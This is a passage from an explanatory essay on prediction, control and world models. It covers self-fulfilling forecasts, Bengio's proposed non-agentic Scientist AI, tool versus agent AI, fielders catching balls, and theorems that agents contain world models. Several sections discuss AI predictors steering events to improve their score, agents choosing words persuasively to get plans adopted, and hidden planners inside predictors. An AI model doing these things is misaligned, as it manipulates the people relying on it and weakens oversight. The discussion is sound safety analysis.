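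Those announcements match the average result but give the listener no useful information. Perdomo shows that a forecast can pass every test of this kind and still have the worst possible score. In his example, the true chance is one percentage point above the announcement if the announcement is 0.5 or less, and one point below it otherwise. Choosing at random between announcing 0.5 and a number just above it matches the average result almost perfectly and has a squared loss of 0.25. Announcing 0 or 1 always misstates the chance by one percentage point, but the loss is only 0.01.

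Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events and not merely match them. Oesterheld and colleagues regard steering for the sake of a score as undesirable, even when the resulting predictions are roughly accurate. They disagree because they set the forecaster different goals. Perdomo's forecaster succeeds by having a low loss on whatever happens, while theirs succeeds by telling listeners what she believes will happen now that they have heard her. When forecasts have no effect on events, the same announcement serves both goals, which is why people could treat prediction as a single goal. When listeners act on a forecast, the best announcement for each goal can differ, so someone has to choose between them.

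### Scientist AI

This choice matters in practice to people who hope to make powerful AI safe by keeping it from acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would generate theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions. It is meant to help researchers, and to estimate the harm that an AI agent's proposed action might cause so that people or software can block the action. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, the system could predict what would happen if it had no influence on the world. This removes the incentive to cause a bank run by predicting one, but the prediction may be wrong about the real world once depositors have read it.

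*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea with a Predictor that learns from a fixed collection of statements, in which most of what people have written appears as "someone claimed X" rather than "X". This is meant to let it explain human goals and lies without adopting them. Its training must also never reward it for the effects of its predictions. Without that rule, a company that kept whichever version proved most accurate after release might choose the one that causes the run by announcing 0.97.

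They prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If we group the possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards doing so. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't supply either number. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or harm by agents built around the Predictor.

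In their treatment of self-fulfilling forecasts, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each announcement, and separate code chooses among the consistent ones by explicit rules that people can inspect. In the bank case, a rule could select 0.1. The system as a whole then has a goal and acts on it, but the goal is in the code, not the Predictor.

One reader of the 2025 proposal objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems, since a program that only grades chess moves becomes a player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves", although nothing inside it has changed. Another participant replied that the difference is one of degree and lies mainly in training. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price, they argued, is much more likely to become a dangerous agent than one trained on answers that are each judged separately. Both points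 seem right, because whether a program is playing chess depends on how we use its output, while its likely behavior in a new situation depends on what it was rewarded for in training.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an earlier case for AI that only advises. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. He calls such a program a tool, whereas an agent would calculate the best action and then carry it out. He argued that a tool has no reason to trick its user, because it isn't trying to maximise anything by what it displays.

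The essayist Gwern quotes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and answers that agents will beat tools. People want directions only as a means of reaching their destination. A human who approves every step also slows the system down. If approval takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human partners eventually became a liability. Gwern writes that by about 2007 their errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Tools also affect the world. For example, so many drivers follow Google Maps that its advice changes the traffic.

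Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This resembles the proof that free information cannot hurt a player who acts alone, and it has a similar limitation. It compares the best possible policies, while a real agent has to learn when acting is a mistake. Gwern acknowledges this by assuming that the agent has enough data and looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. The argument also does not address safety, since an agent that is allowed to act can do harm.

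Still, choosing what to observe can greatly improve prediction. Suppose one of the 1,024 segments of a cable is broken, and a test at any joint shows on which side the break lies. Someone who chooses the joints can halve the possibilities each time and find the break in ten tests. If the joints are picked at random, with repeats allowed, locating the break exactly takes about 1,500 tests on average. An oracle that has to work with whatever data it receives is like someone who has to rely on the random tests.

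Bengio's team answers that an oracle can calculate how much each possible test would probably reveal and recommend the best one for people to carry out. This recovers most of the advantage when tests are slow and few, as in much of science, but less of it when a system has to make thousands of choices a second.

### Choosing what to think about

Many of those rapid choices happen inside the system, since a predictor also has to choose its next thought, and Yudkowsky and Soares count such choices as steering. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they warn that people may not be able to build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts, even though there is an objective standard for predictions. *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, describes how the attempt could fail: an AI that only computes probabilities, and never selects a thought for its likely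 usefulness, might be unable to manage its own reasoning, which would make it safe but useless.

An AI restricted to text is still an agent, not an oracle, if it selects its words for their effects. Arbital contrasts such an agent with a planning oracle, which looks for the plan that would work best if people followed it, without considering whether they will. Suppose plan A would save 100 lives but has a 30 per cent chance of being adopted, and plan B would save 60 with a 90 per cent chance. The planning oracle recommends A. An agent whose goal is to save lives recommends B, because the expected number of lives saved is 54 rather than 30. It also has a reason to describe B as persuasively as possible.

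Bengio and colleagues accept that a good predictor has to choose which statements to consider. In their design, an Explainer proposes statements that might help answer a question, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The Explainer is therefore an agent in a very small game. Its only moves are to propose statements, and training rewards it for how well they explain the fixed data, never for what happens after anyone hears the answer.

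Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that skill at this game is limited to it. A system that learns to plan its own reasoning might learn to plan in general. Bengio and colleagues admit that the Predictor could contain a hidden planner with unstated beliefs. They reply that a dangerous one would have to either show up in the explanations or cause consistent errors about harm, which they expect to be rare. They set out requirements for the Predictor but don't present a finished system, so this expectation remains untested.

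## Acting well without full prediction

An agent can act well while predicting poorly or not at all, the reverse of an oracle, which predicts without acting. Which methods help depends on what the agent can't predict: disturbances, such as a gust that pushes a car sideways; the course of events, such as where a ball will land; or what other players will do.

### Correcting errors without forecasting them

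Suppose a machine has to keep some quantity at a target, and x is its current error. At each step the machine makes a correction u, while something outside adds a push of 2 that the machine knows nothing about:

next x = x + u + 2

If the machine does nothing, the error grows by 2 at every step. Suppose instead it corrects half of the error at each step, so that u = −0.5x. Starting from zero, the error rises to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and settles at 4, where the correction of −2 exactly offsets the push. This is an example of feedback, in which an agent acts on measurements of what has happened so far. This rule stops the drift but leaves a permanent error, because the machine makes no correction when the error is zero.

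A second term removes the permanent error:

u = −0.5x − 0.1 × (sum of all errors so far)

While the error stays above zero, the sum grows and the correction gets stronger. The error disappears when the sum reaches 20, because the correction is then a tenth of 20, which offsets the push. The machine never measures or forecasts the push, though one can ask whether the stored sum amounts to a model of it.

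The table compares these machines with one that forecasts a push of 1.9, subtracts 1.9 at every step, and never checks the result.

| Step | Error with no correction | Forecast of 1.9 | Half the error | Half the error plus a tenth of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.88 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 40 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 200 | 10.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

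The forecast is only 5 per cent too low, and the machine that uses it does best for the first eight steps. After that, its small mistakes add up. If the push changed from 2 to 5, this machine's error would grow by 3.1 a step, while the machine in the last column would bring its error back to zero.

Feedback has weaknesses too. If the push alternates between 2 and −2, the machine that corrects half the error responds one step late, and its error swings between 1.33 and −1.33. An agent that had noticed the pattern could cancel each push as it came. Feedback also fails if the machine is too weak. If it can correct by at most 1 per step, no rule can offset a steady push of 2. Somebody also has to know which direction the correction works in, because a machine with the sign reversed would add to its own error.

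A household thermostat works by feedback. It turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. It doesn't need a weather forecast or a warning that guests are coming. Someone who knows the setting is 20 degrees can predict tomorrow's room temperature quite well, but she can't predict when the heating will come on unless she knows tomorrow's weather.

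William Powers, an American control theorist, extended this idea to living things in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. He claimed that organisms control what they perceive, and vary their actions as needed to do so. In one of his demonstrations, two people hold opposite ends of two rubber bands knotted together. One pulls her end wherever she likes, and the other tries to keep the knot above a dot on the table. His hand ends up roughly mirroring hers. He can do the task by watching only the knot and the dot, although to an observer her movements seem to cause his.

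Powers's claim explains why an organism's actions can vary so much while the result stays the same. It also shows how an agent can fail, since a thermostat with a lamp under it will keep its own sensor at 20 degrees while the room gets cold. If we define intelligence by success, we have to judge the thermostat by the temperature of the room, so an agent that controls its perceptions is effective only as long as those perceptions are a good guide to its goal.

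### Running to catch a ball

A fielder in baseball or cricket has only a few seconds to reach the place where a ball will come down. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that such a player behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations to predict the ball's path. According to *Embodied Heuristics*, even without wind and spin, the calculation would require the ball's initial angle and speed, its mass, the friction of the air, and the strength of gravity.

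In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman found a shortcut. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. The tangent of α is the ball's height above his eyes divided by its horizontal distance from him. Without air resistance, a ball that stays up for T seconds has a height of ½gt(T − t) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball approaches at a horizontal speed v and the fielder is standing where it will land, its distance from him is v(T − t). Therefore

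tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

and the tangent rises at a constant rate. We can picture the tangent as the height of the ball's image on an upright screen in front of the fielder. If he is standing in the wrong place, the image speeds up or slows down. The next table gives the tangent for a ball that stays up for four seconds and approaches at 10 metres a second, with g rounded to 10.

| Seconds in flight | Fielder at the landing place | Fielder 10 m too far back | Fielder 5 m too far forward |
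|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

A fielder can therefore run forward when the image slows down and back when it speeds up, adjusting his speed to keep the image rising at a constant rate. He is using feedback, with the acceleration of the image as the error. He doesn't have to know T, v or where the ball will land.

Chapman assumed that the ball follows a perfect parabola and that the fielder runs at a constant speed, but neither is true in practice. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, give an example in which air resistance shortened a flight from 46 metres to 36. They explain why the rule works anyway. A fielder's angle of gaze drops to 0 degrees if the ball lands in front of him and reaches 90 degrees if it passes over his head. The tangent of the angle is zero in the first case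 and infinite in the second. If the tangent keeps rising at any steady rate, it is positive and finite when the ball comes down, so the fielder avoids both kinds of miss.

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, each running for about 50 balls from a machine 45 metres away. The balls came down up to 10 metres in front of or behind the catcher. In 39 of a sample of 42 successful catches, the acceleration of the ball's image did not differ reliably from zero. The men were still running when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. When the machine sent the ball higher, so that it took about four seconds to come down instead of three, a catcher ran more slowly and still arrived when the ball did.

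A fielder who knew where the ball would land would presumably go there and wait. The fielders didn't do this, so they probably didn't know, but McLeod and Dienes point out that they never tested this directly, and the fielders may have known and ignored it.

A fielder also can't tell from the rule whether he can reach the ball. In one of the filmed misses, the man set off too slowly, the image never stopped accelerating, and he kept running faster until the ball went over his head. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, conclude that people have some other way of judging whether they can catch a ball. Some balls even mislead fielders who follow the rule. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes very high balls with so much spin that their paths form loops near the top. Professional infielders sometimes run back and forth under them, as you would expect if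 they were following the image and didn't know where the ball would land.

### The straight-line rule and the virtual-reality test

Chapman's rule covers balls that fly straight towards the fielder. For balls hit to one side, its supporters add a second rule, such as running so that the ball stays in the same compass direction. Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed in 1995 that one rule is enough. According to them, a fielder runs so that the ball's image travels along a straight line, with its sideways and upward movements in a fixed ratio.

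Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2014), in *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions*, tested whether the background affects how people run to catch a ball. Eleven volunteers caught balls in a gymnasium while projectors moved a pattern of dots across the wall behind the thrower. The moving dots bent the volunteers' running paths, as the straight-line rule predicts if people judge the ball's movement against the background. But someone predicting the landing place could also misjudge the ball against a moving background, so the result doesn't rule out prediction.

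Rules and true prediction lead a good fielder along similar paths when the ball is ordinary. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) therefore used balls whose flight was physically impossible. At Brown University, eight baseball players and four softball players from university teams wore headsets and ran freely around a space 12 metres square while a computer recorded the positions of their heads and gloves (Brown University, 2010). On the impossible flights, the players ran forward or backward to cancel the acceleration of the ball's image, as Chapman's rule requires. The researchers concluded that prediction has little to do with catching a fly ball.

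McBeath's group replies that headsets are not sharp or fast enough to make catching fully realistic, and it cites studies with real footballs and toy helicopters that support the straight-line rule. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) challenges both rules with a model of a fielder who constantly updates a forecast of where and when the ball will land, using what he sees, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity. Under the conditions Fink, Foo and Warren used, this model predicts almost the same running paths as the acceleration rule.

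To separate the predictive model from the acceleration rule, Aguado and López-Moliner changed gravity in a virtual environment. They analysed 11 volunteers who each chased about 900 virtual footballs, with gravity 10 per cent weaker than on Earth, normal, or 10 per cent stronger. The predictive model reproduced how the volunteers' paths changed with gravity, but the acceleration rule did not, even when the researchers gave it extra adjustable settings. The volunteers behaved as if they were combining Earth's gravity, weighted at about 19 per cent, with the simulated gravity, weighted at about 81 per cent.

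This is good evidence that people use some prediction, though the task differed from real catching. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and the volunteers had to press a button when they thought it had landed, which may have encouraged them to predict. In *Catching What We Can't See*, people who intercepted simulated fly balls on a screen also seemed to combine feedback with an expectation of normal gravity, even while the ball was visible. Fielders may well use both methods, but an agent following Chapman's rule could catch most balls without forecasting where they will land.

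### When prediction is worth using

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, argue that the contrast between rules and prediction is partly an illusion. They simulated a catcher with an uncertain model of the ball's flight. At every step he plans the movements that best balance the chance of a catch against effort, makes the first movement, looks again and replans. They gave him none of the fielders' rules, but when he could watch the ball all the way, his runs still obeyed Chapman's rule, the straight-line rule and two others from the literature. *Computational elements of natural vision* points out that the model does not measure or represent any of the angles in the rules.

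So we cannot tell from a film of a fielder whose running obeys Chapman's rule whether he is following the rule or predicting. The simulation shows that for balls like these an agent can behave nearly the same way with a simple rule as with much more computation, which is a reason to use the rule. It doesn't show that real fielders predict.

The two methods differ when a ball flies far over the catcher's head. Running backward is too slow, so the simulated catcher turns away from the ball, sprints towards where he expects it, and turns back to find it. All four rules fail here because the catcher can't keep adjusting to a ball he isn't watching. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays made one of baseball's most famous catches after turning his back on the ball and running to the centre-field fence.

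Belousov and colleagues then varied the catcher's reaction time and the reliability of his model. He relied entirely on his forecast when his reactions were slow and his model was reliable. When the model was unreliable, he looked at the ball more often, because a long forecast from a bad model is little better than a guess. The first forecasting machine in this section's opening table would have benefited from checking in the same way.

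The best way to act also depends on the goal. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) works out the best way to pursue a target that moves in a straight line at constant speed. The strategies range from heading for where the target will be to chasing where it is now. A penalty for being far from the target along the way shifts the best strategy towards chasing. A bodyguard who has to stay close to someone throughout a walk should therefore move differently from a friend who only has to meet her at the end.

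### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots on the principle that "the world is its own best model". Earlier robots had usually built an internal description of the room, planned a route through it and then moved, which was slow and went wrong if somebody moved a chair. Brooks's robots had layers of simple behaviours that ran at the same time. The lowest layer steered away from obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no part of the robot held a full description of the room, because the robot could sense obstacles again instead of remembering where they were.

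One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around offices at MIT collecting empty drink cans. Its hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers, so it didn't have to calculate exactly where the can was. Another, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs by letting each leg respond to what it met.

These robots showed that an agent can do useful things in a messy building with very little forecasting. But the world can serve as its own model only for things the robot can sense now. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected in 1991 that many activities depend on things an agent can't sense, such as a future need it must prepare for. The robot must also be able to recover from its mistakes. It can back away from a wall after touching it, but it has to detect a staircase before driving over the edge.

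The Roomba vacuum cleaner, from a company that Brooks co-founded, shows the strength and limits of the approach. The first models, from 2002, cleaned without a map by bouncing off furniture, following walls and spiralling outward. They eventually covered most of a room but passed over some places many times. In 2015 the company introduced a model that built a map, so it could clean in straight rows, return to its charger and resume where it had stopped. Which machine was better value depended on the size of the home and the price of the sensors.

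### Other players

A push of 2 stays the same whatever the machine does, but an opponent can exploit a fixed response. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always shows the move that would have beaten her opponent's last one. This works very well against someone who always shows rock, but an opponent who works out her rule can beat her in every round by showing scissors after rock, paper after scissors and rock after paper.

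In some games, though, a player can win by reacting, even if her opponent knows exactly what she will do. Suppose Ann and Ben play Nim with two heaps of five objects. Ben moves first, and whoever takes the last object wins. Each time Ben takes objects from one heap, Ann takes the same number from the other. If we treat the difference between the heaps as an error, Ann brings it back to zero after each of Ben's moves. Ben can play in 162 ways, and Ann wins every time without forecasting any of his choices. Equilibrium play in poker also needs no forecast of the particular opponent.

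Ben can predict Ann's moves perfectly and she cannot predict his, yet he loses all 162 games. This counts against the view, in the online post *more on predicting agents*, that one agent is more intelligent than another if it can predict the other and not vice versa. The post imagines an agent whose behaviour follows a mathematical curve and a predictor that can represent only simpler curves, so the predictor's forecasts usually fail. The view has some appeal, since the player who worked out the rock-paper-scissors rule won by prediction. One reader of the post commented that, on this view, nothing would be more intelligent than a true random number generator.

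### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

A spectator can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves. Yudkowsky gives the example of Garry Kasparov playing a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. A weak player watching the game can guess the next move only by looking for the best one she can find, so in any position she would make the same guess whichever of the two was about to move. Her belief that Kasparov is stronger therefore does not change her predictions of single moves, but it leads her to expect the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

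The result of a chess game can be far easier to predict than the moves. A player rated 400 Elo points above his opponent can expect to score 91 per cent of the available points. Suppose a spectator who is a weak player guesses each of his moves correctly one time in three, which would be good for her level. If her guesses are independent, her chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is less than one in 10¹⁹.

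She still needs some knowledge to predict the result. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city she doesn't know. She can't tell where he will turn, and she doesn't need to know where in the city they started. But to predict that they will reach the airport, she has to believe that he wants her to catch the flight, that he can plan a route, and that he knows the roads. If he secretly wants her to stay, she should expect a different destination.

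Some processes without goals also have predictable endings. A ball in a pinball machine will almost certainly end up in the drain, although nobody can predict every bounce. In 1890 the psychologist William James described a useful test, which is to see what happens when something blocks the way. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way they just press against it. Romeo, if a wall separates him from Juliet, looks for another way round. Likewise, the friend will take another road if the usual one is closed, but a pinball will not look for another route if somebody blocks the drain. We can predict where the pinball will end up just from how it tends to move at each point, but for the friend we also need to know where he is trying to go.

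Confidence in the stronger player can be mistaken when the opponent is unusual. A spectator who had watched KataGo beat strong amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary trained against KataGo, would have expected KataGo to beat the adversary too. To predict KataGo's defeat, she would have had to know about its weakness with large groups of stones, which means knowing something about the moves it would make.

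## Does success require a model of the world?

A machine that adds up its past errors can cancel a steady push without measuring or forecasting it. Some theorists would say the machine must still contain a model of the push, because nothing can control a system well without modelling it. Several theorems seem to support this view, but "model" means something different in each. When intelligence is defined by success, the most useful meaning is a world model, which is information that lets one compute, at least approximately, how an agent's actions will affect its environment.

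### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setup, a system is in one of several states, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine a result. A good regulator keeps the results as consistent as possible. They measure this by entropy, which is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows how often each result occurs.

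Suppose the system spends half its time in state A and half in state B. In state A the result is always 1. In state B one response gives 1 and another gives 2. A regulator that always chooses the first response in state B gets 1 every time, so the entropy is zero. If it chooses between the two at random, the result is 1 three times in four, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. A regulator that mixes responses with different results can always be improved. Mixing responses with the same result doesn't raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby regard it as unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds to a given state in the same way every time, which makes its response a function of the state. This is what they mean by a model.

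This result is much weaker than the title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the function may be constant. For example, a shutter that never opens keeps a room dark by day and by night, so it counts as a model of the sky even though its position doesn't show whether the sun is up. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem excludes good regulators that are unnecessarily complex. The definition of "good" is also odd, because a heater stuck at full power qualifies if it always brings a room to 40 degrees, since the outcome then has an entropy of zero.

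John Wentworth, one of the critics, proposed a repair in a 2021 blog post. His regulator receives data about the system's state, rather than the state itself, and condenses the data into a memory before it is given a game to play. If the possible games are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows the best play in all of them contains exactly the probabilities of the system's states, given the data.

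For example, suppose a player watches ten tosses of a coin that may be biased, writes a note, forgets everything else, and then bets on the next toss. If she knows the odds will be even, her note only has to record which side came up more often. If the odds could be anything, she has to record the number of heads, because each of the eleven possible counts gives the next toss a different probability. She can still leave out the order of the tosses. She has to keep a model because she may face many different bets, since success at one kind of bet requires much less.

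### The internal model principle

In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more precise result, the internal model principle. It applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes and add up, and to disturbances that also come from a linear system. According to Ruffini's summary in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that eliminates the error completely and robustly must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance.

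A steady push has a very simple generator, whose rule is "the next push equals this one". The machine's stored sum follows the same rule once the error is zero, because adding zero leaves it unchanged. If the push alternates between 2 and −2, the rule is "the next push is minus this one", and the sum no longer matches it. A suitable machine needs a memory m that changes sign. With x as the error and u as the correction, as before, one such machine is

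u = −0.5x − 0.5m, next m = x − m

When it starts from zero, its errors under the alternating push are 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25 and so on, halving in size each time. The table shows the long-run error for three machines.

| Machine | Steady push of 2 | Push alternating between 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects half the error | 4 | swings between 1.33 and −1.33 |
| Also subtracts a tenth of the sum of errors | 0 | swings between 1.38 and −1.38 |
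| Also subtracts half of the alternating memory | 2.67 | 0 |

Each memory removes only the kind of disturbance it copies. The stored sum is therefore a model of the push, though in a narrow sense. It behaves as the push does, and its final value is proportional to the push. It contains nothing about the effects of the machine's corrections, because the designer already accounted for those when choosing the corrections' sign and size.

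The principle also applies only to perfect control. The machine that corrects half the error has no copy of anything, but it would succeed against either push if the goal were only to keep the error below 5.

Wonham and others later extended the principle beyond linear systems. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) lists the extension's assumptions. The controller cannot affect the source of the disturbances. The whole system eventually reaches the target from any starting state and stays there. Once it is there, the controller runs by itself, without reacting to the thing it controls. Each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system. Under these assumptions, the controller is a simplified copy of the environment. Several environment states may correspond to one controller state, but the controller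 and the environment change in step.

Baltieri and colleagues find the last assumption hard to motivate. The assumption about running without feedback is also strong, because it excludes any controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error, such as a thermostat in a draughty room.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem with no such exceptions by changing the definition of "model". In their theorem, an agent has a model if an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment.

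Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off when it reads 21 and on when it reads 19. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, the temperature moves between 19 and 21 indefinitely. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21, because these beliefs are true at the start of every minute.

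These beliefs also change sensibly. A thermostat that believes the room is at 19 or 20 should expect 20 or 21 after a minute of heating. If it then reads 21, it should conclude that the room is at 21. It switches off, and the observer interprets this state as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. That belief is less specific but still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting.

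They prove that an agent can keep things within acceptable limits, from some starting point, if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs of this kind that always imply its goal is being met. The proof covers systems without randomness that change in discrete steps. The agent does not have to see the whole environment. Even when it is regulating itself, as an animal regulates its body temperature, the beliefs are about its surroundings.

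An observer can attribute a belief even to a doorstop, but because the doorstop has only one internal state, that belief can never change. It is roughly "the door is somewhere it is supposed to be". Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change in detail as she questions witnesses. They place most systems somewhere between the two. They also reject the advice that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model.

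By the theorem, an agent has a model in this sense if and only if it is a good regulator, so learning that it has one tells us only that it regulates well, which we may have known already. We learn more by asking how much the attributed beliefs vary with the agent's state. The beliefs attributed to the thermostat take two values, which are enough for its one goal.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

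Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an agent must contain if it can achieve many goals, rather than the single goal that Virgo and colleagues consider. They describe the agent by a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The same agent can therefore be given different goals at different times.

They build goals out of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may include alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

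The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 has to achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a limited error.

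Their proof is a procedure for extracting these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- ring a bell, then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times; or
- flash a lamp, then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

The robot must ring or flash before it pushes, so its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, the chances are as follows.

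| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | flash the lamp |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | flash the lamp |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | ring the bell |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | ring the bell |

As we raise k, a perfect robot switches from the lamp to the bell at k = 3, so we estimate the chance at 3 in 10. It would switch at the same point for any true chance between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more pushes would narrow this range. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so its choices are less informative. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model from the robot's choices alone.

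Each push counts as two sub-goals (getting to the door and pushing it, then seeing the right result), and the signal is one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. If p is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that

error of the estimate ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 at a goal depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201. Making the goals about four times as deep halves the bound. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.05 if the agent maintains that rate up to a depth of 2,001.

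The bound is less demanding for rare events. If the probability is 0.01, a perfect agent at a depth of 201 could still be wrong by about 0.01, as much as the probability, so it may treat the event as impossible.

### The experiment and the short-sighted agent

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked. For the most trained agents, increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031,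 presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

These agents had explicitly learned a model of the environment and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, even when the agent is far from perfect. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one. The only support for that claim is the theorem.

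Their second theorem concerns agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, we can't infer any limit on a transition probability from its policy. Suppose a robot has a left button and a right button, and each lights a lamp with the same probability. If the goal is a lit lamp at the next step, pressing left is optimal whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. If the robot presses left, we can infer that left is at least as good as right, but not how likely either button is to light the lamp.

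Longer goals reveal more because the questioner can attach a bet to the first action. The robot at the sticky door must commit to "at most three" or "more than three" before anything happens, so it has no feedback to guide its choice. Feedback can help with the rest of the goal, such as getting back to the door after each push, but the proof requires no knowledge of how the robot does that.

### Random choices and hidden states

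*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of the assumptions. Richens and colleagues had considered only agents that always do the same thing in the same situation. Cifuentes shows that an agent that randomises must also contain a world model if its failure rate is below one half. The limit comes from the kind of goal used in the proof. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the bell and the lamp, and then does its best, achieves the goal half the time whatever k is. Since no robot can do better than succeeding every time, this robot's failure rate is at most one half, but we can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

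Below that limit, the guarantee is weaker than for agents that do not randomise. For a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound at a depth of 51 is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. With 25 pushes, "at most twelve openings" covers almost 17 million different sequences of openings and failures, and the agent has to succeed at goals that include all of them as alternatives. For agents that don't randomise, goals with only two sequences are enough. We can ask the robot to choose between one opening and several failures in a row. If the chance of opening is 0.3, a perfect robot prefers three failures (0.34) to one opening (0.30), but prefers one opening to four failures (0.24). From these two choices, we can infer that the chance is between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than we got from ten pushes.

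The result also holds when states are hidden, even if the agent can't see anything. In the proof, a blind robot signals with the bell or the lamp and then moves at random. Since it has unlimited time, it will eventually push the door as often as the goal requires, and it succeeds as often as a robot that can see. Its only decision is which signal to give, and to choose correctly it needs to know how often the door opens.

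Cifuentes acknowledges that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. The result could fail if delay were penalized, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. It does fail if the goals concern the agent's observations rather than the actual state of the world, because an agent that always observes the same thing can satisfy such goals without knowing anything about the world.

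### Which goals require a model

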